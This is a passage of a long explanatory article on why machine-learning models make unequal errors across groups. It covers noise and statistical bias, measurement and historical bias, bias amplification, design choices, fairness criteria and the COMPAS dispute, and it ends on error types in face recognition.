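Ten times as many representative records would cut the variance to about a tenth but leave most of the gap. A more flexible model could remove the part due to statistical bias, but the remaining 5 would persist until the hospital recorded something new about its patients. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if noise differs between groups, equalising the errors requires either more information or worse predictions than the best available. Without new information, this hospital could equalise them only by deliberately making its predictions for the larger group worse.

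The division between noise and statistical bias also depends on which inputs the best possible rule may use. In the threshold example, the minority's 25% error is all statistical bias if that rule may use the group label, but all noise if it may use only the blood level.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three tasks, holding out part of the same data for testing. In the first, a model used US census records of 32,561 people to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men. It also wrongly classified 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of lower-earning women. When the researchers increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in missed high earners shrank by 40%. They extended the curve of errors against training-set size and estimated that, with unlimited data, this gap would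 still be about 4 percentage points and the gap in false positives about 8. The measured gap in false positives was already no larger than that, so more records of the same kind would apparently not reduce it. These estimates assume that errors keep falling along the same curve for training sets far larger than those tested.

The gap between women and men in missed high earners was much wider in executive and managerial jobs, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that a finer classification of managerial jobs might help.

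Their other two tasks had different results. A model that predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients had its lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, even though White patients made up 70.8%, so group size alone evidently does not determine which group gets the most accurate predictions. When the researchers predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, the squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and they estimated that extra reviews from the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

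### Labels that record discrimination or a proxy

The decomposition measures errors against the recorded labels, so it can't detect wrong labels. Chen and colleagues leave that problem aside. Suresh and Guttag treat it as measurement bias and describe factory sites where managers judge the quality of work by counting errors but monitor one site more closely than another.

In a hypothetical example, 5 of every 100 items are faulty at each of two sites. Inspectors check 80% of the output at the first site and 40% at the second, so they record 4 faults per 100 items produced at the first and 2 at the second. A model trained on these records predicts twice as many faults at the first site. Next year's inspections will distort the records in the same way, so the training data and the cases in use have the same distribution. The model therefore passes any test based on the records, including a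 separate test for each site. More records make its estimates more precise but do not remove the false difference. If managers respond by increasing inspections at the first site, the distortion grows.

Labels can also be misleading even when groups are monitored equally, for example when doctors miss more cases of a disease in one group. A college that defines a successful student by grades ignores other signs of success, which may be more common in some groups.

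Suresh and Guttag use two fictional colleagues to show why the source of a bias matters. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. Adding records of women who had heart attacks improves the model. The other trains a hiring model on people's ratings of past candidates, and it rates women lower. When he adds many more women to the data, the model still rates them lower, because the new ratings come from the same kind of judgement as the old ones.

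Historical bias is harder to classify because it requires no wrong label. Garg and colleagues found that word representations trained on a decade's text reflect that decade's stereotypes. The representations may do so quite accurately, but Suresh and Guttag still count the result as a harm because chatbots and translation systems built on them can reinforce the stereotypes. Someone who judges a model only by its fidelity to the text would disagree, and more text from the same decade would not settle the disagreement. Suresh and Guttag recommend better measurement or annotation for measurement bias, but for historical bias they suggest deliberately sampling some cases more or less often than they occur, which again means giving up representative data.

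### Amplified correlations

A model's outputs can also be more skewed than its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examined imSitu, a collection of photographs labeled with the activity and the people and things involved. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but the trained model identified a man as the cook in only 16% of cooking images.

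The researchers calculated men's share of the people doing each activity, both in the training labels and in the model's predictions for new images. Amplification is the increase in the share of whichever gender was more common in the labels. It averaged 5 percentage points across the activities, and 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70%. Men's share of the people "serving" fell from 40% in the labels to 12% in the predictions. Amplification occurred for 46% of the activities. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the new images had the same distribution as the training images, so their explanation does not involve distribution shift.

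Maximizing accuracy can exaggerate a correlation. Suppose a model can tell the cook's gender with certainty in half of the images, and that a third of the cooks in each half are men. If the model answers "woman" for every unclear image, it is wrong about a third of them. If it instead answers "woman" at random for two-thirds of them, to match the training data, it is wrong about four-ninths. The first policy is more accurate, but it halves the share of cooks labeled as men, from 33% to about 17%. That is close to the figure for imSitu, although the actual model may have produced it for a different reason.

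Better cues to gender would help with unclear images, but more photographs of the same kind would not. Zhao and colleagues instead constrained the predictions across the whole test set to keep each activity's gender ratio near its training ratio. This reduced average amplification by 40.5% on imSitu and by 47.5% on COCO, a collection of images labelled with objects, and hardly affected performance.

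Another apparent remedy is to balance the training images so that men and women appear equally often with every label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using models that did not have to predict gender. They trained one classifier to guess a person's gender from the model's outputs and another to guess it from the true labels. Inaccurate outputs reveal less about gender, so they added random errors to the true labels until these were only as accurate as the model. They defined amplification as the difference between the two classifiers' success rates.

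| Training images | Gender guessed correctly from model outputs | From true labels, with random mistakes added | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 76.93% | 56.46% | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 74.83% | 53.20% | 21.63 |
| COCO, original | 70.46% | 60.53% | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 63.22% | 52.85% | 10.37 |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the model's outputs still revealed a good deal. Wang and colleagues think unlabeled features are responsible. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children also appear more often with women, so the model will predict cooking more often for women, even though the training set has equal numbers of male and female cooks.

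The first classifier used the model's numerical scores, which contain more information than the yes-or-no labels the second used. This weakness in the measure could account for part of the difference in every row. Balancing also made the training images unlike the test images, which kept their original mixture. The results for the original images therefore show what happens with representative data, while the other rows show that balancing by label did not eliminate the bias.

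These experiments used models trained for one task on one labelled dataset. Current vision-language models learn from large collections of images and text, and a skew can also enter after training, through examples that users put in the prompt. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tested six of these models and found that examples showing one gender pushed the outputs towards that gender, mainly by making the models worse on the other. This happened when the models wrote captions or predicted pronouns, but not when they answered questions about images. Choosing examples by their similarity to the new image did not help, because the chosen examples had the same gender imbalance as the pool they came from.

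Larger models have not eliminated the general problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 vision-language models. The rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on ordinary image recognition, 0.48 on CelebA, where one misleading correlation matters, and 0.05 on a test with several misleading correlations. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to worst-group accuracy. This gives some support for looking to the data first, although models with better data may also differ in other ways.

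### Compression, private training and other design choices

Models trained on the same representative data can have different disparities if they are trained in different ways. Suresh and Guttag call this learning bias, and one of their examples is *differentially private* training, which limits what anyone can find out from a model about the people in its training data. It typically caps the effect of each example and adds random noise, so the model may fail to learn a pattern that appears in a few dozen records even though it learns those that appear in thousands. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that private training reduced the influence of under-represented data and made the model worse on them.

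The other example is compression, in which engineers often delete many of a network's connections so that it runs faster or uses less memory. Hooker and colleagues found in 2020 that this can widen disparities, and Suresh and Guttag explain that a model with limited capacity keeps information about the most frequent features. More representative data should help with private training, because the same amount of noise then has less effect. It is less promising for compression, because the small model's capacity is unchanged and the rare features are still rare.

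In both examples, the groups that lose are scarce in the data. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, looked for design effects that do not depend on scarcity. They used groups of equal size, with no association between group and label, and drew the training and test images at random from the same collection. For each pair of groups, they first trained a separate model on each group and recorded the gap in accuracy. They then trained one model on both groups together and recorded the gap again. The ratio of the second gap to the first is the *amplification factor*:

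k = gap with joint training / gap with separate training

If separate models reach 90% and 80%, and a joint model reaches 89% and 77%, the gap grows from 10 points to 12 and k is 1.2.

Bell and Sagun built artificial groups from pairs of image categories. An easy group might consist of flowers and aquatic mammals, and a hard one of two kinds of land animal. ResNet-18, a widely used network, had an average factor of 1.19. It learned the easy group faster and remained worse on the hard group even after classifying all the training images correctly. LeNet, an older and smaller network, had a factor of 0.84, but Bell and Sagun caution that the simpler models had poor accuracy overall and may have been too weak to favour either group.

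Amplification peaked early in training, so developers who stop early to save time or avoid memorisation may end up with a larger gap. Widening the network reduced the amplification factor to almost 1. A *gradient penalty*, which alters how sharply the model's output can change with its input, reduced it to below 1.

Bell and Sagun found a similar pattern in household photographs from around the world, which they divided by income into four groups of equal size. Joint training produced a wider gap between the poorest households and each of the other groups than separate training did. This comparison was less controlled than the one with artificial groups, because Bell and Sagun could not match the objects shown across income groups and started from a network already trained on ImageNet. On a dataset of faces, adding images from the worst-served group narrowed the gap, again by making the groups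 unequal in size.

### Whether the algorithm only reflects its data

Many researchers still blame the data for bias. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* makes the general assumption that nobody has coded the algorithm to be biased, and concludes that unfair decisions can be attributed to biases in the data. Stinson recalls a well-known dispute in June 2020, after a tool for sharpening blurry photographs had turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same system trained in Senegal would make everyone look African.

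Stinson thinks the two sides often mean different things by "algorithm". The idea of a biased algorithm sounds absurd if the word means a piece of mathematics, but the bias is obvious if it means a whole automated system with its users and institutions. Stinson uses the word for something in between, a set of rules for a particular task, and asks where in a system a bias arises, separately from who is to blame for it.

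Alphabetical order is one of Stinson's examples. It is harmless for dividing people among registration desks at a conference. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign children to online classes before they had hired enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait two more weeks for school to start. The list of names was complete and correct, so correcting the data could not have removed the disparity.

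Another example is the formula that British authorities used in 2020 to replace cancelled school-leaving exams. It adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results, which were available for every school. But if no pupil at a school had ever received the top grade, the formula could not award it to anyone there. Stinson faults the model for tying individual grades to the school's record, since the grades were supposed to reflect individual achievement.

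The clearest case is *k-means*, a standard method that involves no learning from a sample. It divides data into clusters by keeping points close to the centre of their cluster. Stinson cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues showing that when one group is large and spread out and another is small and far away, the method may place every centre inside the large group. For example, a planner might have to place two clinics along a road where 450 people live at kilometre 0, 450 at kilometre 10, and 40 in a village at kilometre 100. To minimise the total distance that everyone travels, the planner puts the clinics at 0 and 10. The villagers each travel 90 kilometres, for a total of 3,600. If the planner instead puts one clinic in the village and the other at kilometre 5, nobody travels more than 5 kilometres, but the total rises to 4,500. Both plans use the same complete and accurate map, and differ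 only in the quantity that the planner chose to minimise.

None of these procedures would disadvantage a group on every possible dataset. Alphabetical order would have caused no ethnic disparity if surnames had been spread evenly across the alphabet, and a clinic plan that minimises total distance would be unobjectionable if everyone lived in one town. The disparity comes from the rule and the data together. LeCun can correctly say that different data would have produced a different result, but a different algorithm would have too, so this doesn't show that the algorithm did not contribute to the disparity.

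Comparisons between finished products rarely separate the effects of the training data from those of the model. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment in which Rickman took 617 real records from long-term care, swapped the gendered words and asked language models to summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described women's problems in softer, more emotional terms than the same problems in men, while Meta's Llama 3 did not. The article attributes the contrast to training choices, but the two companies also used different training data. Bell and Sagun's comparison is more informative because they held the data fixed and changed only the model.

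The objection is strongest for labels and inputs. A model that faithfully learns from prejudiced ratings does reflect its data, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) likewise attributes noise to how people collect data, not to how a model learns. But the ratings and inputs can still be representative of those the system will encounter in use. Data can therefore be at fault without coming from the wrong population, and LeCun's remedy of a different sample addresses only data that come from the wrong population.

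The dispute matters to developers mainly because it affects where they look for a remedy. Hooker argues that changing the data takes a lot of work, since developers must know in advance which characteristics are causing the harm and have labels for all of them, including their proxies. Changing the design can take less work, but not always. Worst-group training, for instance, is a design change that needs a group label for every example. Training for longer or adding a gradient penalty doesn't need group labels, though developers still need them in the test data to check whether the gap has closed.

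## The view that unequal error rates need not be a fault in the model

On the third view, a performance disparity in representative data doesn't by itself show that the model has a defect. Groups differ in age, income, health and much else, so even the best possible model will usually perform differently on them. It isn't unusual, for example, for a blood test to be less informative about one group than about another. Pfohl and colleagues, who defend this view, call equal performance "an unreliable measure of fairness" when the data match a population that itself contains disparities.

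### Three fairness criteria

Suppose a model gives each person a score R and flags everyone who scores above a threshold. Researchers mainly use three criteria to compare how it treats different groups.

- *Equal selection rates* (demographic parity): the model flags the same share of every group.
- *Equal error rates* (separation): among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group. The groups then have the same *false positive rate*, the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, and the same *false negative rate*, the share of people with the outcome whom it misses.
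- *Sufficiency*: another name for test fairness, under which a score means the same chance of the outcome in every group. Scores meet it if they are *calibrated* in every group, meaning that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome.

Barocas and colleagues reduce the many definitions in the literature to essentially these three, and warn that a model can satisfy any one of them and still be blatantly unfair. The first criterion conflicts with accuracy whenever groups have different *base rates*, the shares of their members who have the outcome. If 11% of one group and 9% of another have a disease, a model that flags exactly the sick people will flag 11% of the first group and 9% of the second.

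### Why unequal base rates force a choice

A perfect model would satisfy the other two criteria. For imperfect models, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that connects the base rate to the errors. It uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p is the base rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

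In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. With a PPV of 0.8, for example, there is one false flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

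Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 80% of the people a model flags have the outcome (a PPV of 0.8), and the model misses 20% of those who have it (an FNR of 0.2). In the first group, the base rate is 50%. The model correctly flags 400 of the 500 people with the outcome and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 without it, so the false positive rate is 20%. In the second group, the base rate is 20%. The model correctly flags 160 of the 200 people with the outcome and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 without it, so the false positive rate is 5%. A person without the outcome is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both.

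Equal PPV is closely related to sufficiency but applies to flags instead of scores. Calibrated scores don't guarantee it, because the people above the threshold in one group may have higher scores on average than those in the other. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. If scores are calibrated, average scores can't be equal across groups both among people with the outcome and among people without it, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. All three conditions can hold approximately only if the data are close to one of these exceptions.

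### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, judges mainly saw it when deciding whether to release people before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), an article for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, compared the scores with defendants' records over the following two years. It counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest as reoffending.

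| ProPublica's figures for Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows. In a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also argued that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias, and they found that COMPAS passed a check of its calibration. It is now common to conclude that both sides were right, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does.

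They were right about their own figures. The identity makes some imbalance unavoidable when base rates differ, but the difference in base rates doesn't explain the whole gap. If Black defendants had the same PPV and false negative rate as White defendants, their higher base rate would give them a false positive rate of about 38%. The actual rate is 45%, mainly because COMPAS gave high scores to a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White ones.

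Chouldechova considered two alternatives. Northpointe could have kept the PPV at 59% for both groups and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level, but the score would then have missed around 70% of Black reoffenders. It could instead have equalized the error rates by letting a high score imply a different chance of reoffending for each group. If both groups had the overall rates that ProPublica reported, a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 37%, the PPV would be about 67% for Black defendants and 56% for White defendants. Chouldechova thinks accepting some difference in PPV may be the best option in some cases.

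Differences in recorded criminal history don't fully account for the gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. The odds were still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

ProPublica also made an error in processing its data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it had kept too many reoffenders in the dataset, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those is calculated only among people with the same outcome. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction.

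### What the best model achieves

Chouldechova's identity starts from base rates and doesn't explain why they differ. Pfohl and colleagues begin one step earlier, with diagrams of how inputs X, outcomes Y and groups A are related. They describe four simple differences between groups, which they call "shifts". For each, they work out which criteria the best possible model is certain to meet, with and without the group label as an input.

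| Difference between groups | Invented example | Best model without group label | Best model with group label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate: P(X) differs, P(Y given X) doesn't | One group is older, and age raises the risk equally in both. | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Outcome: P(Y given X) differs, P(X) doesn't | The same blood level means illness in one group and health in the other. | Neither | Sufficiency |
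| Label: P(Y) differs, P(X given Y) doesn't | An infection is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both. | Equal error rates | Sufficiency |
| Presentation: P(X given Y) differs, P(Y) doesn't | Heart attacks are equally common but cause different symptoms. | Neither | Sufficiency |

Error rates are equal in only one case, the infection example with a model that uses only symptoms. Sick people have the same symptoms whatever their group, so the model gives them the same distribution of scores in each group, and the same is true of healthy people. If the model also uses group membership, its scores can reflect the higher infection rate in one group, and the error rates are no longer equal.

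Pfohl and colleagues simulated each kind of difference with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing. In the label simulation, half of one group and a tenth of the other had the outcome. In both groups, a single measurement averaged 1 in people with the outcome and −1 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1. With these settings, groups of equal size and a threshold of 50%, the best possible models would have the following error rates.

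| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Without group label:** false positive rate | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| False negative rate | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| All errors | 18.0% | 9.8% |
| **With group label:** false positive rate | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| False negative rate | 15.9% | 53.9% |
| All errors | 15.9% | 7.0% |

Adding the group label makes the model more accurate on average for both groups, and requiring equal error rates would rule out that improvement. But in the group with the lower base rate, the share of cases that the model misses rises from 28% to 54%. If the outcome is a treatable disease, the sick members of that group have reason to object, although a hospital that cared about missed cases would use a threshold well below 50%.

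The simulations generally agreed with the theory. Adding the group label made the scores calibrated in every group, and it improved the predicted probabilities in all four settings except the covariate one, where group membership adds nothing once the model knows X. False positives and false negatives often moved in opposite directions.

Researchers working with real data have to infer its causal structure. Pfohl and colleagues used US Census Bureau records from California to predict whether each of about 950,000 people earned more than $50,000, and whether each of about 730,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The share earning more than $50,000 ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among White people, and the share with public insurance ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people. Using people's race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions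 for nearly every group, but improved the income predictions only slightly. The income task therefore looks closer to a pure covariate difference. Even so, the income scores were miscalibrated for the smallest group, a mixed category of 8,910 people. Training a separate model for that group corrected this, but adding the group label to the shared model did not, possibly because the group was so small.

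### Tests that allow for differences between groups

A *disaggregated evaluation* measures a system's performance separately for each group. If unequal results don't show a fault in the model, developers need another way to identify one. Pfohl and colleagues propose a *weighted evaluation*, which compares a group with the whole population, reweighted to resemble the group in some chosen respect V.

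Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong about 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, whatever their group. Older patients make up 30% of the population, so the overall error rate is 9.5%. In one group they make up 80%, and the error rate is 17%. The evaluator gives every patient in the population a weight proportional to P(A = a | V), the chance that someone of that age belongs to the group. The weights raise the share of older patients to 80% and the population's error rate to 17%. The difference between the group's result and the weighted result,

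T_a = performance in group a − weighted performance in the population,

is then zero, so age explains the disparity. If the group's real error rate were 22%, five points would remain for the evaluator to explain.

The same calculation tests *conditional independence*, which means that group membership gives no further information about scores and outcomes once V is known. If V is the full set of inputs and the model sees nothing else, a nonzero T_a is evidence that the same inputs go with different outcomes in different groups. If V is the score, a nonzero T_a is evidence against sufficiency.

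Testing for sufficiency would reveal the problem in the earlier threshold example. The best single score for blood levels between 0 and 1 is 90%, which is slightly too low for the majority and far too high for the minority. Even under the third view, then, not every disparity in representative data is acceptable, and this one is a reason to give the model more information.

When groups differ only in their inputs, any model that ignores group membership passes a test that controls for those inputs, however inaccurate it is. Poor models can also satisfy sufficiency. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out the opposite risk, that evaluators who leave out a relevant factor will mistake a spurious correlation for a meaningful disparity. It describes most well-known evaluations as exploratory because conclusive ones must account for everything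 that affects performance.

All these tests assume that the evaluation data represent the population. *Selection bias*, where some people are more likely than others to enter the data, is a distribution shift in the strict sense and can invalidate the tests. If selection depends only on inputs or group membership, the best model that uses a group label remains calibrated in the full population. If selection depends only on the outcome, the scores are too high or too low, but a given score still corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. If selection depends on the outcome together with inputs or group membership, the same score may correspond to different probabilities in different groups.

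One of the simulations by Pfohl and colleagues had this last kind of selection. People without the outcome entered the data 80% of the time. People with it entered 50% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. Among people who entered the data and whose true risk was 50%, only 38% of the first group and 24% of the second had the outcome, so the best model for these data would give them those scores. The scores would pass a calibration test on the selected data because the same people are missing from it. To detect the error, an evaluator would need to know how people entered the data or have a sample from the full population.

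### The case for accurate scores and a common threshold

Pfohl and colleagues assume that predicting accurately for every group serves fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue for that assumption in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and then applying the same threshold to everyone.

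Their argument starts from the costs and benefits of each decision. Suppose detaining a defendant has a cost c, and preventing a violent crime has a benefit b. Detaining someone with a probability r of committing such a crime has an expected benefit of r × b, so it is worthwhile when r is above c/b. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%. Provided that costs and benefits are the same for everyone, any other threshold means detaining some people who should go free or releasing some who should be detained.

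Error rates depend on everyone above or below the threshold, including people far from it. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. A group with more high-risk members will usually have a higher false positive rate even if the court applies the same standard to everyone. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated that to equalise false positive rates with the least overall harm, a court would have to replace the common threshold of 25% with thresholds of 17% for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (One sentence in their paper swaps these figures, which contradicts its conclusion.) The court would then detain some White defendants with a risk of 20% while releasing Black defendants with a risk of 30%. If those released reoffended, their victims would probably come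 mostly from their own communities.

A high false positive rate also doesn't show that a model has worse information about a group. Predictions of violent reoffending ranked Black defendants by risk slightly better than they ranked White defendants, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants worse by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the average score. This made the false positive rates equal, but the AUC for Black defendants fell to 0.57, so a court using the scores would be choosing whom to detain almost at random.

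The false positive rate can also fall when a group's situation gets worse. Suppose 1,000 Black defendants would not reoffend if released, and a court detains 300 of them. Police then start arresting people for minor drug offences and bring in another 500 low-risk Black defendants, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls from 30% to 20%, although the court still detains the same 300 people and 500 more have been arrested.

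In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) apply the argument to medicine, where a patient's interests are easier to identify. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans have diabetes, and one recommendation is to test anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. Under that rule, doctors would test 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of White Americans without it. To test equal shares of the two groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for White patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they needed, and some White patients would have an unnecessary one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best policy violates both equal selection rates and equal false positive rates. They mention a 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass,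 that would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates.

A model may need the group label to be accurate. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with 65% of men with the same score. Using the same score threshold for both is therefore stricter for women. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to avoid this. Leaving race out of the diabetes model has a similar effect, because a threshold set at 1.5% risk then corresponds to an actual risk of 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients.

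Corbett-Davies and Goel don't think calibration is enough either. Suppose Black and White applicants within each neighbourhood default on loans equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in neighbourhoods with higher default rates. A bank that chooses to ignore income and credit history and scores people only by neighbourhood will have calibrated scores, but it can still discriminate by using them to refuse loans to creditworthy Black applicants.

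### Recorded base rates and existing disadvantage

The third view depends heavily on base rates, which may be a product of discrimination. Chouldechova notes that her data record arrests, but what matters is who reoffended. In the figures she cites, US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 60% of both Black and White defendants reoffend, but police catch 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the White ones. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, as in Broward County. As with the factory inspections, a score could pass every test based on the records and still exaggerate the difference in reoffending.

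Corbett-Davies and Goel accept the objection, and call errors in recorded outcomes perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They think the objection is stronger for drug offences than for violent crime. Black and Hispanic people who commit drug offences are more likely to be arrested than White people who do the same, but for violent crime the racial mix of people arrested is close to the mix of offenders that victims report. The gap for violent crime, between 21% and 12%, is therefore harder to dismiss than the gap for all offences, between 51% and 39%.

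Correctly measured differences can also have unjust causes. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination has contributed to differences in reoffending, but think it misleading to call a model unfair for identifying them accurately. Their argument holds for the model as an estimate of risk, but it doesn't settle what a court should do with the estimate, which they treat as a separate question. Using the same threshold for everyone is best only if a mistake does equal harm whoever suffers it. They allow that detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, which could justify different thresholds, and that the same might be true of Black and White defendants. Lenders might also set different standards to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

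Even an accurate model can make an existing disadvantage worse, as Pfohl and colleagues concede. They hold that fairness depends on what a policy does to people and isn't an inherent property of a model. Chouldechova shows how the harm can arise with a simple sentencing rule that gives the maximum penalty to everyone with a high score and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is

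(maximum − minimum) × (FPR of Black defendants − FPR of White defendants)

If defendants labelled high risk serve 12 months and those labelled low risk serve none, ProPublica's error rates imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve about two and a half months longer on average than White defendants who would not have. Among people who do reoffend, Black defendants also serve longer, though the difference is slightly smaller. People could lose jobs and homes because of the extra months, which could increase the differences that the next model learns.

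The harm in this example depends on the penalty. US federal courts use another risk score to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, so a false positive may give someone support they did not strictly need. Barocas and colleagues similarly suggest that a court could offer transport and child care to defendants who are likely to miss a court date, instead of punishing them for the prediction.

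## Does the make-up of training data explain unequal face recognition?

Unequal base rates explained part of the gap in error rates for COMPAS, but they explain little of the gap in face recognition. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, and a tester can use the same proportion of matching pairs for every group. Researchers can also train the same network on different mixtures of people to measure how much of the disparity comes from the mixture.

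### Recognition and classification

The best-known figures on this subject come from gender classification, a different task from face recognition. A gender classifier labels the face in a single photograph as male or female, while face recognition decides whether two photographs show the same person. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers and found that one misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of research at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame, observes that press coverage generally ignored the distinction between the two tasks. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka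 (2019) object that people cite studies of gender classifiers to criticize recognition algorithms that those studies never tested.

Training data affect gender classification and face recognition differently. A gender classifier is trained on the same two categories it will later use. The people a recognition network is used on, however, are almost never in its training data. The network therefore learns to turn any face into a list of numbers (512 in ArcFace, a widely used network), so that photographs of the same person give more similar lists than photographs of different people. To compare two photographs, the system calculates a similarity score for their lists and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. Adding women to the training data thus helps only if the network learns features that distinguish women it wasn't trained on.

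*Gender Shades* is still good evidence that a commercial face-analysis product can fail one group badly. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that both disparities and average errors were falling in May 2026 among the newest programs for estimating age from faces, but that doesn't show that face recognition has improved too.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

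A recognition system can make two kinds of mistake. Its *false match rate* is how often it links photographs of two different people, and its *false non-match rate* is how often it fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the similarity threshold for a match lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

Most systems use one threshold for everybody. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a system usually cannot adjust itself to the person in the photograph. If pairs of strangers in one group tend to get higher similarity scores than pairs of strangers in another, the first group will have more false matches.

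A small difference in scores between groups can produce a large difference in false match rates. Suppose scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group A and on 1 in group B. With a threshold of 4, about 1 pair in 32,000 is a false match in group A and about 1 in 740 in group B, a ratio of 43. Raising group B's threshold to 5 would make the rates equal, but if scores for matching pairs are centred on 7 in both groups, with the same standard deviation, it would also raise group B's false non-match rate from 0.1% to 2.3%.

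Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for measuring false non-matches at a fixed false match rate instead of a fixed threshold. In the example, fixing the false match rate would mean using a threshold of 4 for group A and 5 for group B. Researchers would then find that the system misses more people in group B. But the real system uses a threshold of 4 for both groups, at which it misses equal shares of each and produces 43 times as many false matches in group B.

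The two errors also harm different people. Someone whose phone doesn't recognise them can try again, but a false match lets a stranger in. When Apple introduced face recognition on the iPhone in 2017, it put the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at about 1 in 1,000,000. Some Chinese users soon reported that their phones opened for other people. A random person usually differs from the owner in age, sex or ethnicity, so the false match rate for random people can be much lower than the rate for people who resemble the owner. NIST therefore compares photographs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

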